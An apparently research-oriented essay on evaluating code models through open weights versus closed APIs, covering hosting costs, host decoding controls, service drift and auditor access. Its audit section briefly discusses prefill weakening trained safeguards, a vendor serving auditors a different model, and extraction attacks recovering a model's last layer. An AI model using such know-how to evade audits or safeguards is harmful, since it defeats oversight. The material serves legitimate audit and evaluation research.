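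Easy benchmarks hide the gap between open and closed models. On SvelteBench, one developer's test of code for the Svelte web framework, 31 of 246 entries score 100%, including Google's open-weight Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 93.3%, the same as a compressed 27-billion-parameter Qwen model running on a local machine. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using a single set of benchmarks for models from different periods, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

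Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. K3.1 Pro may therefore be a poor substitute for a closed model in a study of exploits, even if the two write ordinary code equally well.

### What the largest ones cost to run

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with the same 2.8 trillion parameters. K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026). The model uses only about 104 billion parameters per token, but all 2.8 trillion must be in fast memory because the next token may use different ones. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run such models.

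字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026) gives purchase prices in China, converted here at 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 64 NVIDIA B200 | $3.7 million, chips only |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 16 NVIDIA H200 | $540,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 8 NVIDIA H200 | $270,000 |

快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, puts the hardware for K3 at about $2.4 million and its power draw at 45 kilowatts. The recommendation of 64 chips probably reflects the need for speed and many simultaneous users. K3 needs just over two terabytes of memory in use, which eleven B200s could hold, so an evaluator who can accept slower output might manage with fewer than 64. Renting can also reduce the cost. If a chip rents for $4 an hour, 64 chips cost about $43,000 a week.

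Moonshot's API charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports an average cost of $2.11 per task on the Intelligence Index, so 500 tasks of similar length would cost about $1,055. The $2.4 million for hardware would buy 240 billion output tokens from the API. Few evaluations need that many, so the reasons to buy machines are control and secrecy rather than price.

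### Which controls a host leaves available

Most evaluators will therefore use the largest open-weight models through a hosting provider. 张 (2026) reports in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* that Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean all supported Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out.

The software that hosts use can do more than they may offer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's download page, gives a command that starts it in vLLM. A vLLM server can apply a temperature, a logit bias or a grammar, return logprobs for a limited number of candidates, and continue raw text from any point. Each host decides which of these features customers get. Four test requests show what a particular host allows:

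- Send raw text that ends in `best =`. If the reply starts with a value, the host continues the prefix. If it starts with an explanation, the host has probably wrapped the text in a chat template, and rollback will not work properly.
- Give the token for `0` a logit bias of −100 and repeat the request 20 times. That token should never come next.
- Ask for 20 logprobs at each position, count how many arrive, and check whether they cover the reasoning as well as the answer.
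- Attach a grammar that accepts only the word `yes`, and ask a question whose answer is no.

A host that passes all four checks can support custom stop rules, simple rollback and grammars. But it won't run a customer's constraint code between tokens, so type checking, AdapTrack and entropy over the full vocabulary need a private server. For a reasoning model, the evaluator also has to write the template's markers into the raw text by hand, since a wrong marker can change how the model behaves.

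*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared research service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which keeps large open-weight models loaded and runs experiments that researchers send as Python code. The code can read and change a model's internal states, including those that produce the logits. However, researchers can use only the models the service hosts, and many of them share the machines, so an experiment with thousands of rollbacks may have to wait.

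### When the service changes during a study

A closed model can change between evaluations. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same easy programming problems. The share of answers that ran exactly as the model had written them fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop occurred because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code that are not valid Python. An evaluator who extracted the code before running it would have seen a very different trend.

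A fixed version name does not protect against server faults. In September 2025, Anthropic described three faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers during August and early September. One sent some requests to the wrong kind of server, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. The third could drop the most probable token from the candidates. For example, dropping `in` after `for n` would almost always break the program.

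Anthropic's own evaluations had not caught the faults. Customers were even less able to catch them, because without logprobs they could not tell whether the server had dropped the right token or the model had chosen the wrong one. A host can make the same kind of mistake when serving an open-weight model, but the evaluator can run a trusted copy and compare the two.

Vendors also withdraw models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, a year after the date in the model's name, and the API now returns an error for it. Researchers who want to replicate a result on it need Anthropic's permission, which they can request through the company's External Researcher Access Program. A reader who wants to check a result on Qwen3-0.6B needs only the revision number and a copy of the files.

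An evaluator using a closed API can detect some changes to the service by running a small fixed set of tasks on the first day, on the last day, and whenever the main results look odd. If the score changes by more than it varies between repeated runs on one day, the service has probably changed, and results from before and after the change should not be averaged together.

### Identical settings for open and closed models

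In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) compared eight open-weight models with GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 under what they call "identical evaluation conditions". They altered each task by removing a requirement, making the wording vaguer or adding typing errors, then checked whether the models' programs still passed. They report using temperature 0 for every model and state that a second run would give identical results.

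OpenAI's API probably could not apply a temperature of 0 to GPT-5 mini. According to OpenAI's guide to a later model, GPT-5.2, requests to GPT-5 mini return an error if they set a temperature. Either some software dropped the setting, or the runs used a different model. One of the paper's tables names GPT-4o mini, which accepts temperature 0, where the others name GPT-5 mini. But the numbers in that table fit the scores for GPT-5 mini. When a requirement was removed, 17 HumanEval tasks went from pass to fail and one went from fail to pass, a net loss of 16 out of 164, or 9.8 points. The score listed for GPT-5 mini fell by 9.7. Both names evidently refer to the same runs, but it is unclear from the paper which model produced them.

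Claude Sonnet 4 accepts temperature 0 only when its extended reasoning is switched off, although the study classes it as a reasoning model. Even at temperature 0, a shared server can return different results for the same prompt, because rounding depends on the other requests in the batch.

These doubts affect one of the paper's main findings. On LiveCodeBench, vaguer wording turned 62 of the OpenAI model's failures into passes and 62 of its passes into failures. Akli and colleagues conclude that vague wording helps on some tasks and harms on others. Suppose the wording makes no difference, and the model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on any run. Then the chance of a fail followed by a pass is $(1-p_i)\,p_i$, the same as the chance of a pass followed by a fail. Random sampling alone would therefore produce about equal numbers of changes in both directions. Running the original prompts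 twice would show how many of the 62 changes in each direction sampling alone could explain.

This objection applies much less to the open-weight results, because the researchers ran the models on their own GPUs with greedy decoding. Akli and colleagues also studied 52 improved tasks by hand, all from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Access to the weights let them look for a cause by measuring the models' attention. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of it fell on the task description. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% fell on the input and output formats and the examples, which often stayed the same when the wording changed. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could measure this on the two closed models.

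Wu, Wang and Fan make a more careful comparison and state its conditions. They say that open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters perform in the same range as four mid-priced APIs when no model may use tools, and they treat the APIs' stronger reasoning modes separately.

A study that compares open-weight and closed models can give both the same prompts, tests and number of attempts, but it cannot match their number format or hidden reasoning. On the newest APIs, it can match the temperature only at the vendor's default. The evaluator can at least save each request exactly as the server received it, sample every closed model several times at its default settings, and run the open-weight models both at those settings and at temperature 0.

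### Whether the gains survive in stronger models

Most experiments on control of decoding used models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, many of them from 2023 and 2024. Such models make mistakes that Claude Fable 5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro seldom makes, so a control that prevents those mistakes may achieve nothing at the frontier. This is the most serious objection to the whole line of work, and a little arithmetic shows when it holds. Let $e$ be the share of tasks that fail because of an error the control can catch, $r$ the share of these that it repairs, and $d$ the share of all tasks on which it spoils a correct program. Then

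$$\text{gain} = e\,r - d$$

Better models have a smaller $e$, but nothing makes $d$ shrink along with it.

The TypeScript experiments of Biagiola and colleagues closely match this case. Type constraints are sure to catch only programs that do not compile, so the third column below is an upper limit on what they could add directly. All figures are for temperature 0.1.

| Model | Benchmark | Programs that did not compile | Change in pass rate with constraints |
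|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | HumanEval | 8.2% | −3.7 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | MBPP | 12.9% | −5.5 points |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | HumanEval | 1.9% | −10.0 points |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | MBPP | 3.6% | −9.4 points |

Biagiola and colleagues conclude that an incomplete constrainer harms small models most, because they run out of time or tokens more often. In these results, though, the larger model lost more points on both benchmarks because it had more correct programs that the constrainer could break, and its loss was also slightly larger as a proportion of its score.

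A complete grammar does no such damage, but it helps larger models less. For TOML files, the 2-billion-parameter model wrote invalid documents about 40% of the time, the 32-billion model 10%, and the 80-billion model 0.2%, not counting timeouts. The grammar's benefit fell from a large gain for the smallest model to none for the largest, so the objection is right for syntax and types.

It is weaker where the model lacks information. Wu, Wang and Fan tested documentation and repair on electricity-grid tasks, and these raised the scores of all four APIs and of every model with 7 billion to 480 billion parameters. The study did not control decoding, and some of the gain came from the extra attempts. But the result shows that large models also fail when they don't know a library, and constraints from an API specification supply the same kind of knowledge. They also did worse when the task description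 was incomplete. Both closed models that Akli and colleagues tested lost about 9.7 points on HumanEval when a requirement was missing, and no decoding method can restore a missing requirement.

The little evidence on security suggests the opposite, since the entropy gate of Hu and colleagues helped their strongest model most. But that model has only 14 billion parameters and still got most tasks wrong.

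The case for rollback is unsettled. It can act on any failure that a visible test exposes, so it could still help K3.1 Pro, which fails about a third of Terminal-Bench. But an agent's failure may come from a bad plan, or from a command that deleted a file. Deleting tokens does not bring the file back, so the evaluator would have to restore the agent's whole working environment along with the text. Moonshot released AgentEnv with K3 for this purpose. It can save, restore and copy an agent's environment quickly, according to 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*.

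An open-weight model only about three months behind the frontier makes the objection testable. The experiment would compare rollback and restarts with equal compute on models of several sizes, giving stronger models harder tasks so that each solves about half without help. If rollback's advantage still shrinks steadily as models get larger, it will probably be small on closed models too. If the advantage persists up to and including K3.1 Pro, there is good reason to ask a vendor for access to try rollback on a closed model.

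### How much access auditors need

The choice is harder for auditors, who have to judge a particular closed model and cannot substitute an open one. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than prompts and answers. With the weights, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine internal states, and train the model further to bring out abilities it does not normally show. Angell and colleagues' work on rare failures supports this argument. They estimated a probability with about 500 altered samples, while ordinary sampling would have needed tens of thousands.

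Vendors have several strong arguments for limiting access. Weights are very valuable and easy to copy, so each additional person or machine with access increases the risk of a leak. Detailed outputs can reveal trade secrets or help a competitor train a rival model. Unrestricted control of decoding can weaken safeguards learned in training. Much of an audit also doesn't require this access, because anyone can measure common failures from the model's text alone.

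Supervised access answers most of these worries. The auditor works on the vendor's premises or through a restricted interface, under contract, and the vendor keeps the weights and logs every request. Casper and colleagues themselves recommend such safeguards. The article that O'Reilly republished proposes a separate advanced interface for ordinary developers, with prefill, branching, grammars and the top 20 logprobs. It suggests that vendors could screen prefilled text with the classifiers they already use against malicious prompts. This screening may stop crude attacks, but the article doesn't test it, and an interface open to everyone would still help people distill the model.

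Approved auditors could do much of this testing with two functions, one that returns the probability of a text they supply and one that continues from an edited prefix. The first reveals little about the model if the vendor limits its use. For a model 4,000 units wide with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the attack of Carlini and colleagues would need some 16 million values to find the width and 400 million to recover the last layer. An auditor who checks the four tokens of `, verify=False` after 10,000 different prefixes receives 40,000 values.

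A vendor that supervises an audit can see what the auditor is looking for, and could serve the auditor a different model from the one its customers use. The auditor can check for this by applying the statistical test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed for hosts to answers from the public and supervised APIs. The test would also detect differences in safeguards between the two, so the vendor would have to disclose those first. Anthropic keeps a retired model available through its researcher program, but doesn't promise extra control over decoding in the release notes.

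### The least access that answers each question

| Research question | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| How often does a particular product write wrong or insecure code? | Text from its API |
| Do documentation, a new prompt or repair messages help? | Text from any API |
| Does a failure occur more than once in 1,000 programs? | Text from any API |
| Has a service changed since last month? | Text from its API, and saved results on a fixed set of tasks |
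| Does a grammar for a small language help? | An API or host that accepts grammars |
| Where was the model uncertain? | Logprobs for the top candidates |
| How likely is one exact string after a given prefix? | Logprobs for text that the evaluator supplies |
| Does simple rollback beat restarts? | A host that continues an edited prefix |
| Does a type checker, a custom penalty or AdapTrack help? | Weights on a private server |
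| Can another laboratory reproduce the output exactly? | Weights, with the same software and hardware |
| Which internal states predict a failure? | Weights, or a research service that exposes internal states |
| Does a closed model have a dangerous behaviour too rare to sample? | Supervised access at the vendor |
| Does rollback improve a closed frontier model? | Supervised access with an editable prefix |
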